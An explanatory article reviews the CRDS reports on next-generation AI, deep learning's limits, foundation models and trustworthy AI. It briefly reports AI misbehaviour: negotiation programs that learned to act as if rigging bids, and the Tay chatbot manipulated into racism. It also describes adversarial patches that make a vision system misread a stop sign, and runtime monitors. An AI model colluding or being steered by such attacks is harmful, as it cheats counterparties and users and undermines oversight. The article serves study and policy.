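# The Japan Science and Technology Agency's CRDS reports on next-generation AI and foundation models

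## CRDS, its AI reports and the limits it saw in deep learning

The Center for Research and Development Strategy (CRDS) is a public think tank inside the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), which is under Japan's Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology. It surveys research fields, compares Japan's standing in them with that of other countries, and advises policymakers on which research deserves public money. It has regularly covered artificial intelligence (AI) since 2018.

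Much of CRDS's writing on AI concerns deep learning, the method behind most of today's AI. In deep learning, a computer adjusts the connections of a many-layered artificial neural network until the network fits a large body of data. In March 2020 CRDS argued that deep learning had three limits and that Japan should fund research on a successor. Less than three years later the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a deep-learning system that could converse, write and program, and CRDS had to work out which of the limits still applied.

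### How CRDS makes a proposal

CRDS publishes strategic proposals, which recommend lines of research, separately from its surveys of whole fields. In March 2020 it published the proposal *第4世代AIの研究開発* ("Research and development of fourth-generation AI"), with an appendix that describes how it was made. A CRDS committee chose the theme, and a team worked on it from June 2019 to February 2020. Between July 2019 and January 2020 the team consulted 28 experts, mostly professors at Japanese universities, with a few from companies such as Panasonic and the AI firm Preferred Networks. On 30 January 2020 the team held a five-hour workshop in Tokyo. Five researchers gave talks, and the participants then discussed the core technical challenges of next-generation AI and how meeting them would affect society and industry.

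CRDS consulted widely, but it started from an idea close to its eventual conclusion. It traces that idea to a public symposium at the University of Tokyo in January 2018, whose title already mentioned merging deep learning with symbolic reasoning. Seven of the eight speakers that CRDS names from that symposium and its 2019 sequel are also among the 28 experts, and the title of the 2020 workshop mentioned the merger too. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what leading Japanese researchers thought worth trying, but weaker evidence that deep learning alone would not be enough.

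### The reports

JST CRDS's *人工知能研究の新潮流2025* (2025) includes a catalogue of the earlier reports. With the surveys of February 2026 added, the main ones are these:

- **March 2018:** a strategic proposal on information technology that helps people make decisions and reach agreement in a complex society.
- **December 2018:** a strategic proposal on a new kind of software engineering, to make AI systems safe and reliable.
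- **March 2020:** the strategic proposal on fourth-generation AI.
- **June 2021:** the first *New Trends in Artificial Intelligence Research*, which drew the proposals and field surveys together and asked where Japan could win.
- **August 2021:** a strategic proposal on scientific discovery with AI and large data.
- **September 2022:** a strategic proposal on building trust in a digital society.
- **July 2023:** JST CRDS's *人工知能研究の新潮流2* (2023), the second *New Trends*, which revised the earlier case in the light of foundation models and generative AI.
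- **March 2024:** a strategic proposal on next-generation AI models, the term that CRDS now uses for what should follow today's systems.
- **Early 2025:** the third *New Trends*, from JST CRDS, with more weight on AI risk and on AI in science.
- **February 2026:** JST CRDS's *AIモデル* (2026), or "AI models", one of a set of field surveys. Others in the set cover human intelligence, the coexistence of people and AI, and defences against AI risk.

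### The generations of AI

CRDS divides the history of AI into generations by the method that drove each boom. First-generation AI, in the late 1950s and the 1960s, relied on searching through possible solutions. CRDS calls these programs "just like toy systems" in its English summary of *Research and Development on the Fourth Generation of AI* (2020). Second-generation AI, in the 1980s, used handwritten dictionaries and rules. It led to real products, such as software that converts typed Japanese syllables into characters, but was then held back by the limits of writing rules by hand. Third-generation AI, from the 2000s on, learns rules or models from large datasets, mainly through deep learning.

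Fourth-generation AI meant a system, not yet built, that would handle both pattern processing and symbolic reasoning within one design. CRDS drew on a distinction that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous, between fast-response and deliberative intelligence. Fast-response intelligence is intuitive and habitual, and CRDS equated it with the deep learning of 2020. Deliberative intelligence is slow and logical, and it uses language and makes plans. People have both kinds, and CRDS thought that AI would need them too.

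Foundation models, which are trained on large and varied data and can be adapted to many tasks, did not fit the scheme well. A third-generation system needed separate training for each task, whereas a single foundation model could translate, summarise, answer questions and write programs when instructed in ordinary language. JST CRDS nevertheless placed these models at generation 3.5 in 2023, because their design was still deep learning at very large scale and they covered only part of deliberative intelligence. They still fell short at logical inference and at building an argument.

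JST CRDS kept the 3.5 label in 2025, even though it counted generative AI as the start of a fourth AI boom. By then the label rested mainly on the argument from design, since the basic principle and architecture were still those of the third generation. Better reasoning would undo the argument from ability but not the one from design, so a neural network that reasoned without fault could stay at 3.5 forever. The label is therefore a poor guide to what a system can do, though it is useful for telling what the system is made of.

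### Data and computing

CRDS acknowledged what deep learning had achieved by 2020, listing victories over professionals at Go and six-player poker, and image recognition that had reportedly passed human accuracy in 2015. Its first criticism was that deep learning needed so much data and computing. Systems learned from examples that people had labelled with the right answer, and the number of images or words in training had reached the hundreds of millions. Computing had grown along with the data. CRDS cited an estimate that, at cloud-computing rates, one training run cost $6,900 for BERT, a language model that led the accuracy rankings in 2018, and $61,000 for XLNet, which led them in 2019. It also reproduced an OpenAI chart showing that the computing used for well-known systems rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, the image recogniser that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, and AlphaGo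 Zero, a Go program of 2017.

By 2023 half of the complaint no longer applied, because developers had turned to self-supervised learning. In this method, the computer hides part of a text, the model predicts the missing words, and the computer checks the prediction against the original, so nobody has to label the data at this stage. People still compare sample answers later so that developers can tune a model to human preferences, but human work no longer limits how much data a model can learn from.

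JST CRDS reported that training had become more expensive. Developers no longer had to label the data, so they could train models on far more text. They had reason to do so because OpenAI had found a scaling law in 2020, under which a model's predictions improve in a regular way as computing, data and model size increase together. One training run now cost more than 100 million yen, about $700,000 at the time. CRDS added in a footnote that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put the cost of training GPT-4 at over $100 million. That is more than 1,600 times the XLNet estimate from four years earlier, though the XLNet figure is an outsider's calculation and Altman's is a remark from an interview.

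CRDS compared these figures with the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. The comparison is loose, because 20 watts is the power a brain draws while it works, whereas training is done once for a model that millions of people may then use. The brain does show that intelligence is physically possible with far less energy. CRDS concluded roughly this, that there was room to look for a different architecture. It does not follow that adding symbolic reasoning to a neural network would save energy.

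The complaint about deep learning's demand for computing still seems to hold. The price of training runs is hard to compare directly because OpenAI and Google stopped publishing technical details of their leading models, including their size, around 2023, as JST CRDS noted. Model size gives a rougher measure. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and by 2024 large models had reached about a trillion, according to JST CRDS. The same survey found that electricity use was rising both in training models and in running them.

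However, JST CRDS pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in December 2024 and January 2025 released models that rivalled OpenAI's at much lower cost. CRDS also described several ways to cut costs, such as running only the parts of a model that an input needs, or training a small model on the outputs of a large one. A given level of ability can therefore get cheaper while total demand for computing and electricity keeps rising. The concern CRDS raised about computing in 2020 was right and has remained so. Its complaint about labelled data was already becoming outdated when it was published, because BERT, which CRDS cited as an example of expense, learned by guessing hidden words, a technique that needs no labelled data. CRDS described this technique in the same proposal but judged that it worked only in very limited cases.

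### Situations outside the training data

A system that learns from examples relies on new cases resembling them. It can fill the gaps between the examples sensibly, but JST CRDS warned that its behaviour beyond them is unpredictable and that it may give a wrong answer with high confidence. The most vivid evidence came from researchers who added a few small black and white patches to a stop sign that an image-recognition system had read correctly. A human driver would hardly notice such patches, but the system then read the sign as a speed-limit sign. A car that relied on such a system might drive through the junction without stopping.

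The example mixes failures caused by new situations, such as an unfamiliar object or odd weather, with failures caused by deliberate attacks. The altered sign is an attack, because somebody searched for a change that would fool the system. A system can become much better at handling new situations and still be fooled by a deliberate attack.

In 2023 JST CRDS thought the weakness had been somewhat reduced. Foundation models answered as if they had grasped relations at a certain level of abstraction, which suggested that they could reason within a limited range. CRDS added that this was only a guess, since nobody had explained how the models did it. The models were weak at dealing with the physical world because they had learned mostly from text, which is poor preparation for tasks such as picking up a cup.

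Robotics has advanced a long way since then. JST CRDS described how Google and its partner Everyday Robots built RT-1, a robot-control model released in December 2022. They ran 13 robots for 17 months and recorded 130,000 episodes covering more than 700 tasks. The model succeeded 97% of the time on those tasks, which were in its training data. Its 2023 successor, RT-2, also learned from text and images on the web, and could handle objects that RT-1 had never learned about. In October 2024 the American start-up Physical Intelligence showed a model that folded laundry, cleared tables and assembled boxes. The company had trained it on a shared public collection of robot data and 10,000 hours of its own recordings from seven types of robot.

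Engineers have dealt with unfamiliar situations largely by training models on more situations, so that fewer are unfamiliar. CRDS makes much the same point when it explains that robots need models of their own because real objects and places are so varied that a model has to learn from a great many situations, on real machines or in simulation. This is useful progress, but it has eased the second limit partly by worsening the first, because somebody has to collect that experience and pay for the computing.

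Language models have also helped robots work out what a situation calls for. In August 2022 Google and Everyday Robots presented PaLM-SayCan, which used a language model to choose a robot's actions. When someone said they had spilled a drink and asked for help, the robot went to fetch a sponge. It could choose only from skills its developers had defined beforehand. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics goes further by using one model to assess the surroundings and plan many steps, and a second to turn the plan into movement. Version 1.5, from September 2025, added a way to transfer skills to robots with different bodies.

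Much of this evidence comes from demonstrations, which show what a robot can do but not how often it fails. The problems that CRDS still considered open for robot models included adapting plans and movements to varied surroundings, bodies and objects, controlling force flexibly, and handling objects dexterously.

It was fair to describe AI as "weak in the physical world" in 2023, but that is now too strong, and "unreliable outside familiar settings" would be closer. This doesn't change the stop sign example, because a demonstration under ordinary conditions doesn't show how a system handles the worst case, which is what an attacker looks for. In its 2026 survey, JST CRDS still listed defences against attacks on generative AI among the techniques that developers need.

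### Meaning and explanation

The third limit was that deep learning handled meaning badly, though it was good with patterns. In 2018 computers had beaten the human score on a standard test of reading comprehension, but CRDS's analysis was that they did it by picking up statistical regularities in the questions and passages. When researchers gave the systems text that made no sense, they found the familiar patterns and answered anyway. CRDS reported that machines still scored far below people on questions chosen to require real understanding.

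CRDS also complained that a neural network's decisions are hard to explain. The network learns a vast set of numbers, the strengths of its connections, and no one can read the reason for a decision from them. If a system marks a person as suspicious, it cannot give that person a reason. If a self-driving car crashes, investigators may find the movement that caused the crash and still not know whether to blame a programming error, skewed data or the driver's settings. Explanation is a separate problem from understanding, because a system might understand a text and still be unable to explain its answer, while a simple rule-based program can show every step without understanding anything.

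The 2023 reassessment was the least satisfactory of the three. JST CRDS repeated the passage on reading comprehension almost word for word, including the claim that machines remained far below people on the hard questions, and cited no new scores in that passage for ChatGPT or its rivals. It argued instead that such a system predicts the next word from statistics and so does not understand what it writes, and that this is why it does badly at calculation and at predictions from physical laws. Yet a few pages earlier CRDS had reported that ChatGPT and GPT-4 performed at the level of the top 10% on the American bar examination. The fact that a model produces its answer by predicting the next word does not settle what it had to learn to predict well.

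CRDS conceded that models might have improved at explanation, since users had found that chain-of-thought prompting could get a model to set out its working step by step. It still judged the models weak at planning and at building a chain of logic to a result. Of its judgements, this one has held up worst, given the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026.

### What CRDS wrote in February 2026

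By early 2026, the list of weaknesses no longer included the shortage of labelled data, but it now included safety. JST CRDS recalled that people had at first expected generative AI to have trouble with logic and accuracy, action in the physical world, safety and reliability, and resource use. CRDS now described the models' improvement as extremely rapid and wrote that work to overcome these problems was well under way, except for resource use. The models still needed enormous amounts of data, electricity and computing, and CRDS again cited the 20-watt human brain as a reason to look for an alternative.

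CRDS changed its view most on deliberative intelligence. In 2020 it expected this to come from symbolic processing. In 2026 it acknowledged that neural networks were starting to provide it themselves through reasoning models, which spend extra time working through intermediate steps before they answer. It singled out long-term memory and the accumulation of knowledge and experience as the models' remaining weaknesses.

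CRDS no longer gave a verdict on whether models understand meaning and now treated the question as open. It cited research on "Potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages of Russian legend, in which a model answers a question about a concept correctly but then fails a simple exercise that applies it. This is better evidence than the argument from next-word prediction, because it tests what a model does, and the model could pass or fail. CRDS also reported a proposal to grade understanding in three layers, covering concepts, the state of the world, and underlying principles, so that researchers could measure how far a model's understanding extends.

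In 2026, CRDS reported that researchers disagreed about whether scale would overcome the remaining weaknesses. Some expect larger versions of the current architecture to reach and surpass human-level AI. Others think that obstacles such as long-range planning, common sense and understanding the physical world will require something new. CRDS had agreed with the second group in 2020, but in 2026 it described both positions without taking a side.

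## Fourth-generation AI and how foundation models changed the proposal

In 2020 CRDS did take a side on whether deep learning would be enough, and it gave its reasons. The argument that JST CRDS made for a new kind of AI has five steps:

1. Deep learning supplies only fast-response intelligence. It works by induction, building rules from many examples.
2. Its three limits come from a lack of deliberative intelligence, which works by deduction from general knowledge and rules.
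3. People have both kinds. They learn without masses of labelled examples and apply what they have learned to new cases.
4. Engineers have long combined learned programs and rule-based ones loosely, and this has not cured the limits.
5. Researchers should therefore merge the two kinds of intelligence within one design, which CRDS called integrated AI.

CRDS's *人工知能研究の新潮流２* (2023) explains most clearly how deduction would help. A system that already has some rules needs fewer examples, can apply the rules to cases unlike any in its training data, and can cite them when asked for a reason.

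CRDS also described a case in which researchers used machine learning to optimise programs that negotiate deals automatically, and the programs learned to behave as if they were rigging bids. The programs had no rule against collusion, so someone had to impose one from outside.

### Kahneman's two systems

The claim about people comes from psychology and brain science. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Daniel Kahneman divided human decision-making into System 1, which is fast, unconscious and wordless, as when we recognise a face, and System 2, which is deliberate and conscious, as when we do long division. JST CRDS added work by the neuroscientist Masamichi Sakagami and colleagues, who found a similar split in the brain. The basal ganglia, deep in the brain, link events directly to the chance of a reward, while the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, links them through an internal model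 of the situation.

This is good evidence that a mind can benefit from both kinds of thinking, but it doesn't show how to build the slow kind. CRDS assumed that slow thinking would come mainly from programs that manipulate symbols by rules. But since the brain is itself a network of neurons, an artificial neural network might instead learn to think slowly, in words and step by step, with no separate symbolic part.

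Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, took roughly this view in "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning", a 2019 lecture at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. According to JST CRDS, Bengio said that deep learning so far corresponded to System 1 and that its future lay in System 2. He added that this would not be a return to classical symbolic AI, and that attention and consciousness would play important parts. CRDS wrote that Bengio had described exactly the direction it was proposing. The two did share a goal, but they appear to have differed on the means, since CRDS's summary recommended bringing the properties of rule-based, second-generation AI into deep learning.

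The body of the proposal is closer to Bengio's view. CRDS expected most work on a unified design to start from brain-inspired neural networks and extend them from perception and movement to language and logic. Toshikazu Fukushima's *次世代AI研究開発(2)さらなる進化に向けて* (2020), a set of slides by the leader of the CRDS team, explains that deep learning had begun to process symbols in a "soft" way, so a merger under one approach now looked possible.

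In 2020, "merging" could therefore mean either joining a neural network to a separate program that manipulates symbols or building a neural network that manipulates symbols itself. CRDS's proposal allowed for both, and how well it has held up depends a good deal on which one CRDS meant.

### The four research tasks

JST CRDS divided the work on integrated AI into four tasks, each with examples of techniques to start from.

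One task was to build AI that acquires knowledge and grows without labelled data. CRDS suggested predictive learning, in which a robot predicts the result of an action, performs it and learns from the difference between the prediction and what happens. The observed result serves as the right answer, so nobody has to prepare one. CRDS put self-supervised learning, in which a model fills in hidden words, under the same task. It noted that both techniques removed the need for labels but needed even more computing. It also quoted Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory and in 2016 compared intelligence to a cake, with learning without labels as the cake itself and learning from labelled examples as only the icing. LeCun said that researchers knew how to make the icing but not the cake.

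CRDS proposed a safety envelope to make AI behave safely and robustly in the real world. Engineers use logic to set bounds in advance, and a learned program may act only within them. For example, a car might learn to drive smoothly, while a fixed rule keeps it at least its braking distance from the vehicle ahead. However, engineers had to build much of this afresh for each application. Researchers were also trying to translate observations into logical statements to guarantee and explain a system's behaviour, but this worked only in toy worlds or under narrow conditions.

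A third task was to reason and act in ways that suit the context. The example was a knowledge graph, a map of concepts and the relations between them. Engineers can connect one to a neural network to constrain the network's answers or help people interpret them. CRDS admitted that the hardest reading-comprehension questions remained unsolved.

The remaining task was to find the principles of intelligence and use them to handle both kinds of thinking in one framework. The starting point was a set of designs that link perception and movement with language and logic, so that each side helps the other learn.

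CRDS kept this search for principles separate from the other tasks, which aimed at particular functions, because it feared that work on functions alone would produce a separate fix for each problem and never a general design. It also expected such work to stall at some point because the problems were hard, and discoveries about principles might then get it moving again. Work on functions could also help the search for principles, because if several fixes each brought some improvement, whatever they had in common would be a clue to the underlying principle.

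### Loose and tight combinations

The argument depends on what counts as a loose combination. In an appendix, JST CRDS sorted the existing attempts into six types:

1. Loose combination. Engineers put a learned component inside a conventional program, or use logic to restrict or check a learned component from outside. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is a case of the former, because it searches through possible moves and uses machine learning to make the search efficient.
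2. Knowledge inside deep learning. The Israeli company AI21 Labs built WordNet, a network of word meanings, into the language model BERT so that it could predict what a word meant in context. Fujitsu linked a neural network to a knowledge graph to make its findings about genetic mutations and disease easier to interpret.
3. Simulation combined with learning from data. Weather forecasters run equations forward and use real observations to correct the results.
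4. Translation into logic. IBM researchers converted pictures of simple puzzles into logical statements and passed these to an existing planning program, which worked out the steps to the goal.
5. Neural and symbolic systems merged. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) trained a system to recognise objects in pictures and to answer questions about them, and it learned visual concepts, words and sentence meanings together.
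6. Symbol emergence robotics. Robots acquire concepts and words by interacting with their surroundings. CRDS regarded this as a research philosophy more than a design, and expected the resulting systems to resemble the fifth type.

In a loose combination, each part does its own job and passes on the result, whereas in a tight one the parts shape each other as they learn. Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo proposed a two-storey model in which the lower storey predicts what a system will perceive and the upper storey predicts what people will say. The storeys share an internal structure and train together, which speeds up learning. The upper storey can also drive the lower one, so that words call up something like a mental image. That was still an idea for future work, and the MIT system had been tried only on scenes of simple blocks.

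The robotics research addresses symbol grounding, the old puzzle of how the symbols in a computer become connected to real things. Some Japanese researchers think this framing is wrong because it assumes that the symbols come first. Languages divide up the world differently. The Japanese word *ao*, for example, is usually translated as "blue" but also covers some things that English speakers call green. In their view, a robot should form its categories through experience, with other speakers around it, rather than start from a ready-made dictionary.

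By June 2022, JST CRDS was also drawing attention to combining machine learning with simulation, a more modest approach with growing practical promise. Simulation can help where data are scarce, such as in emergencies or when designing a new product.

The six types cast doubt on the claim that loose combinations are not enough. AlphaGo is a loose combination, and it beat the world's best Go players. The safety envelope is also a loose combination, although CRDS offered it as a starting point for its own research programme. Loose combinations seem to work well when someone can write down the rules exactly, as with Go or a braking distance.

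The claim is more convincing for common sense, where nobody has managed to do that. JST CRDS cited Cyc, an American project that had spent 35 years putting everyday knowledge into machine-readable form. Its strictly defined symbols still could not handle the nuances of human concepts or the ambiguity of ordinary language. This is a reason to want something better than rules added to a neural network, but also a reason to be cautious about symbolic methods themselves.

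### What foundation models changed

In the terms of the 2020 plan, the companies that scaled up language models were working on functions. They took self-supervised learning, one of the techniques on CRDS's list for doing without labelled data, and applied it to far more text with far larger networks. This one technique, from one task, produced a general-purpose model that also eased some of the problems in the other tasks, rather than the separate fixes CRDS had feared. The companies did not have to wait for a theory of intelligence to do this.

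The search for principles had fallen behind practice, since nobody could explain why foundation models worked so well. In 2023 CRDS therefore wanted researchers to learn not only from human intelligence, as it had previously hoped, but also from foundation models, as a powerful kind of intelligence unlike our own. It expected the principles of fourth-generation AI to come from both.

On the human side, CRDS described two models. One is a dual-process model, which diagrams Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. It divides thinking into taking in the situation, judging it and acting. The fast route goes straight from perception to movement, while the slow one passes through language and knowledge. CRDS thought that older deep learning covered the fast route and that foundation models covered part of the slow one. A robot might form a good internal picture of a kitchen through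 perception, but it would still need the slow route to work out a sensible order for tidying up. This largely repeats the 2020 argument.

The developmental model is a newer part of the argument and comes from research on how infants learn. The brain uses an internal model to predict the signals that will arrive from the body and the surroundings, and compares its predictions with what arrives. It can reduce the error by correcting the model or by acting to bring the signals closer to the prediction. If a baby expects a rattle to make a noise and hears nothing, the baby can learn that this rattle is silent or shake it harder. Researchers hope that this one rule, minimising prediction error, can explain how people develop perception, language, reasoning and action. A more general version is called the free-energy principle.

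A language model learns in a similar way, by predicting what comes next and correcting its errors. The main difference is that the baby can change what comes next by shaking the rattle, while a model learning from a fixed body of text cannot change the next word. JST CRDS therefore hoped that the developmental approach would help with action in the physical world.

### The proposal of March 2024

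Before its next strategic proposal, JST CRDS interviewed more than 50 experts. It settled on five problems for next-generation AI models to overcome: resource efficiency, action in the physical world, logic, reliability and safety. It also observed that current models do not form their own goals, but left this off the list because it was unsure whether future AI should.

CRDS then compared four approaches and rated how far each was likely to help:

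| Approach | Resource efficiency | Physical action | Logic | Reliability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add tools and training to foundation models | Worse | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| Work out how foundation models function, then redesign them | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Derive new principles from human intelligence | Promising | Promising | Promising | Limited | Promising |
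| Develop intelligence through relations with people and society | Unknown | Limited | Limited | Promising | Promising |

The additions in the top row include search engines, programs for mathematics or physical simulation, data on robot movements, and training on human feedback. CRDS thought these could fix particular weaknesses but would increase the demand for data and computing. CRDS made no forecast for the second approach because researchers did not yet know how the models worked. If they learned how a model comes to state falsehoods confidently, for instance, they might see what to change in its design.

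The third approach covers the dual-process and developmental models. CRDS argued that a system able to reason from the top down could collect only the data it needed, which would save resources, and that this control would also make the system easier to keep safe. The bottom row, the least familiar, reflects CRDS's view that a more capable AI is not automatically more trustworthy, because people still cannot see how it works. One idea was to build "common ground", the shared background that two people rely on in conversation, which CRDS thought chatbots only appeared to have.

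These ratings are forecasts, and the highest went to the approach CRDS had favoured since 2020, which had so far produced mostly prototypes. The list is still much broader than the earlier proposal, with symbolic reasoning now one idea within one of four approaches. The core research task was to find the basic principles and architecture of the next model. CRDS left most of the work of improving and applying existing models to the companies and laboratories already doing it.

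CRDS explained that the "next-generation AI model" is still fourth-generation AI in its scheme of generations. Foundation models had performed surprisingly well since the 2020 proposal, so CRDS reconsidered the possible routes to fourth-generation AI and included more of them. A diagram shows the change as two circles, a smaller one for the 2020 idea and a larger one for the 2024 idea, with the label "Fourth-generation AI?" Broadening the proposal was a sensible response to the evidence, but it also made the prediction much harder to disprove, since almost any successor to today's models could now count as the fourth generation.

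In 2025 JST CRDS still held its broader aim, that next-generation models should both explain how foundation models work and overcome their problems. In February 2026 it was still interested in integration, but now of perception, language and action, which researchers had mostly studied separately until about the 2010s. Its keywords for the field include reasoning models and world models, but not symbolic reasoning.

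### Mathematical proof as a test

In its 2023 report, CRDS called models that predict the next word weak at building an argument. Its 2024 report went further, stating that foundation models do not construct arguments or carry out logical operations at all, because they return the most probable continuation.

Mathematics is a good test of logical reasoning because a single bad step can ruin a proof. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. One of them, AlphaProof, combined a language model with the learning method behind the company's game-playing programs. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step ("AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems", Google DeepMind, 2024). A year later an advanced version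 of Google's Gemini model solved five of that year's six problems within the contest's time limit. According to "Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad" (Google DeepMind, 2025), the model worked in ordinary language throughout, and the contest's graders marked its proofs.

These results are strong evidence against the 2024 claim, at least as a claim about what such models can ever do. Gemini still writes its output one piece at a time, each following from what came before, which CRDS thought ruled out logic. However, it is more than a next-word predictor in the original sense, because Google DeepMind also used reinforcement learning to train it to reason over many steps.

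What the results mean for integrated AI is less clear, because AlphaProof relied on Lean, a purely symbolic system. CRDS classifies a logical program that checks a learned system's output from outside as a loose combination. AlphaProof learned from the proofs that Lean accepted, but Lean did not learn, so the two parts did not shape each other.

One interpretation is that CRDS was right that AI needed deliberative intelligence but wrong about how AI would get it, which was through larger neural networks and further training, much as Bengio had expected. Gemini, for example, wrote its proofs without translating them into Lean.

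The other interpretation is that the checker shows why AI still needs symbolic methods. Lean gave AlphaProof a reliable signal to learn from, because a faulty proof cannot pass by sounding plausible. Gemini's proofs needed expert graders, which is manageable for six contest problems but much less so for a very long proof or thousands of proofs.

The argument that the proposed route was wrong better explains where the reasoning came from, but the checker matters more for training a system and trusting its output. Neither interpretation supports CRDS's claim that the two kinds of intelligence must merge within one design, since a loose combination was enough even if AI did need a symbolic system here.

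Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because its rules are exact, as in Go. No existing program can check in the same way whether a contract is fair or a robot has tidied a kitchen sensibly. A loose combination helps much less with such problems, and it is still an open question whether they need a tighter design or just better neural networks.

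## Risk, trustworthy AI and trust

CRDS's second line of research, trustworthy AI, covers what society requires of AI besides accuracy and performance. The difficulty of checking an AI system's work is a recurring problem here too.

### From principles to problems

In March 2019 the Japanese government adopted its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which rest on human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Six of the seven principles cover human-centredness, education, privacy, security, fair competition and innovation, and the other covers fairness, accountability and transparency. The European Commission and the Chinese government also issued principles that year, and 42 countries signed a set from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

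Many of these principles concern the attitudes of people who build or use AI. But JST CRDS pointed out that some require more than good intentions, because whether a system is fair, transparent or secure depends heavily on its algorithm. CRDS also took "human-centric" to mean that people can control the system. At a press briefing in January 2020, JST CRDS said that building an AI system that met the principles would take new technical research.

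CRDS described five social problems that such research had to deal with:

1. Black box. Since a neural network's decisions are hard to explain, nobody can guarantee its behaviour.
2. Bias. A system picks up the slant of its training data. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that discriminated against women, having learned from past hires who were mostly men. Other systems have overestimated how likely people of a particular race were to reoffend.
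3. Vulnerability. People can make a system fail on purpose, as with the altered stop sign. In March 2016 Microsoft shut down Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, after 16 hours because malicious users had taught it racist ideas.
4. Quality assurance. Engineers cannot tell how much testing is enough. Volvo built a system to detect large animals on the road, and it recognised deer but not kangaroos.
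5. Fakes. AI can produce videos, voices and text that people take for real.

Unlike the other problems, such as bias in recruiting tools, fakes get worse as the technology gets better. An improved voice generator, for example, is also more useful to fraudsters. CRDS recognised this difference in 2020, when it treated fakes as a threat to human decisions and the other four problems as faults in AI systems. That year it also listed a sixth problem, the manipulation of opinion through social media, which it later discussed as part of the difficulty of making decisions.

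### Why ordinary testing breaks down

CRDS's December 2018 proposal on AI software engineering deals with faults in AI systems, starting from a change in how people make software. Suppose a factory wants to detect faulty machines. A programmer can write a rule that reports a fault whenever the temperature exceeds 90°C. The rule also defines the right answer, so a tester can try 89°C and 91°C and know what should happen. With machine learning, engineers instead supply examples of normal and faulty machines, and the computer works out the boundary between them. Nobody has defined the right answer for a machine unlike any of the examples, so a tester has nothing to compare the result with.

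Software engineers usually divide a system into smaller and smaller parts, then test the smallest parts, combinations of them, and finally the whole. This works only if a part that has passed its test keeps behaving the same way. Engineers say that in machine learning "changing anything changes everything", because all the training examples together determine the same large set of numbers, so adding one example can change the behaviour of the whole system.

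Engineers in the factory might learn of a machine that failed at 85°C. With a written program, they would edit one line and retest whatever depends on it. If they instead add the case to the training data, the retrained system may also change its output for a different machine that it previously classified correctly. One example among millions usually changes very little, but engineers cannot know in advance which one will matter, so they have to repeat their old tests after every change.

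CRDS called for research on the quality of the learned component, the safety of the whole system, the black-box problem and more efficient engineering methods. It also raised the need for safety standards and independent evaluation. At the 2020 briefing, JST CRDS showed what some of this work looked like:

- In a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, a separate monitor watches what goes into and comes out of the learned component, and can stop it when it behaves unexpectedly. This is close in spirit to the safety envelope.
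- Researchers at Columbia University generate test cases that activate as much of a neural network as possible.
- A method called LIME makes small changes to an input and observes which of them most affect the answer. This gives a rough explanation of a decision without opening the black box.

Monitoring looks the most dependable of these because it works even if nobody understands the network. However, somebody has to define what counts as unexpected, which is much easier for a car's speed than for a conversation. The Columbia method measures how much of the network the tests have exercised, but the tests can still miss real-world situations. For example, engineers could activate every part of an animal detector without ever showing it a kangaroo. JST CRDS accepted in 2025 that explanations have limits because they are only approximations.

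CRDS recalled in 2023 that very few people had shared its concern in 2018 and that the field had since become very active. Its proposal was well timed, but others already shared the concern. A Japanese research group on machine-learning engineering and an industry consortium on AI quality had both formed in April 2018, eight months before the proposal.

### Helping people decide

Better engineering does little to help people decide what to believe. CRDS had addressed this problem in March 2018, in its proposal on support for decisions and consensus.

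The proposal draws on two ideas about human judgement, bounded rationality and confirmation bias. Bounded rationality is the economist Herbert Simon's point that nobody can gather all the relevant information, list every option and foresee every consequence. JST CRDS argued that information technology had made this worse because a decision may now depend on, and affect, far more things than anyone can keep in mind. Confirmation bias is the tendency to collect information that suits us and ignore the rest. On social media, people can surround themselves with those who agree with them and pass on a false story without reading it properly.

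CRDS wanted software that would help people deliberate but leave the decisions to them. It would find options people had overlooked, help them resist manipulation, and support groups whose members hold different values. CRDS described supporting such groups as basic research that also matters for the other two aims. Machine learning can often find a good answer when everyone agrees on what to maximise, but when values conflict, people also rely on empathy and practical wisdom. CRDS therefore wanted researchers to draw on psychology, law and ethics as well as computer science.

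Some prototypes already existed. Researchers at Tohoku University built a system that searches the web for statements for and against a claim and shows their sources. D-Agree, a system at the Nagoya Institute of Technology, maps the arguments in a large online discussion and uses an automated facilitator to help the group towards agreement.

These tools should help people who lack information but will do less for people who do not want to hear the other side. CRDS also warned that users might see such help as censorship or an attempt to steer their thinking, and said developers should therefore let them see how it works. That warning matters more now that people ask chatbots for both sides of an argument, because they are relying on the chatbot to choose which points to include.

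### Three aspects of trust

The September 2022 proposal shifted its focus from individual decisions to society as a whole. CRDS defines trust as being able to think that another party will not betray one's expectations. People who trust each other can act quickly and spend less effort on checking. According to CRDS, trust used to rest on face-to-face relationships and shared rules. These now cover less of life, because people deal with strangers online, depend on systems they do not understand and face more skilful deception.

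CRDS divides trust into three aspects:

- **Authenticity of the source:** whether a person or thing is what it claims to be.
- **Truth of the content:** whether what someone says or shows is true.
- **Predictability of behaviour:** whether a person or system will act as expected, and whether others can cope if it does not.

The incidents CRDS lists include a 2019 telephone fraud. The chief executive of a British energy company followed instructions from a voice faked to sound like the head of its parent company, and lost 220,000 euros. CRDS gives the case only a line, but the three aspects help explain what went wrong.

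The executive relied on the voice to identify the caller, but the fraudsters had copied it. Calling back on a known number would have tested whether the caller was genuine. The instruction also implied that the parent company wanted the money paid, which someone could have checked with its finance department. Finally, the executive expected the money to reach the intended recipient. A compulsory delay on large payments would have left time to stop the transfer if that proved wrong.

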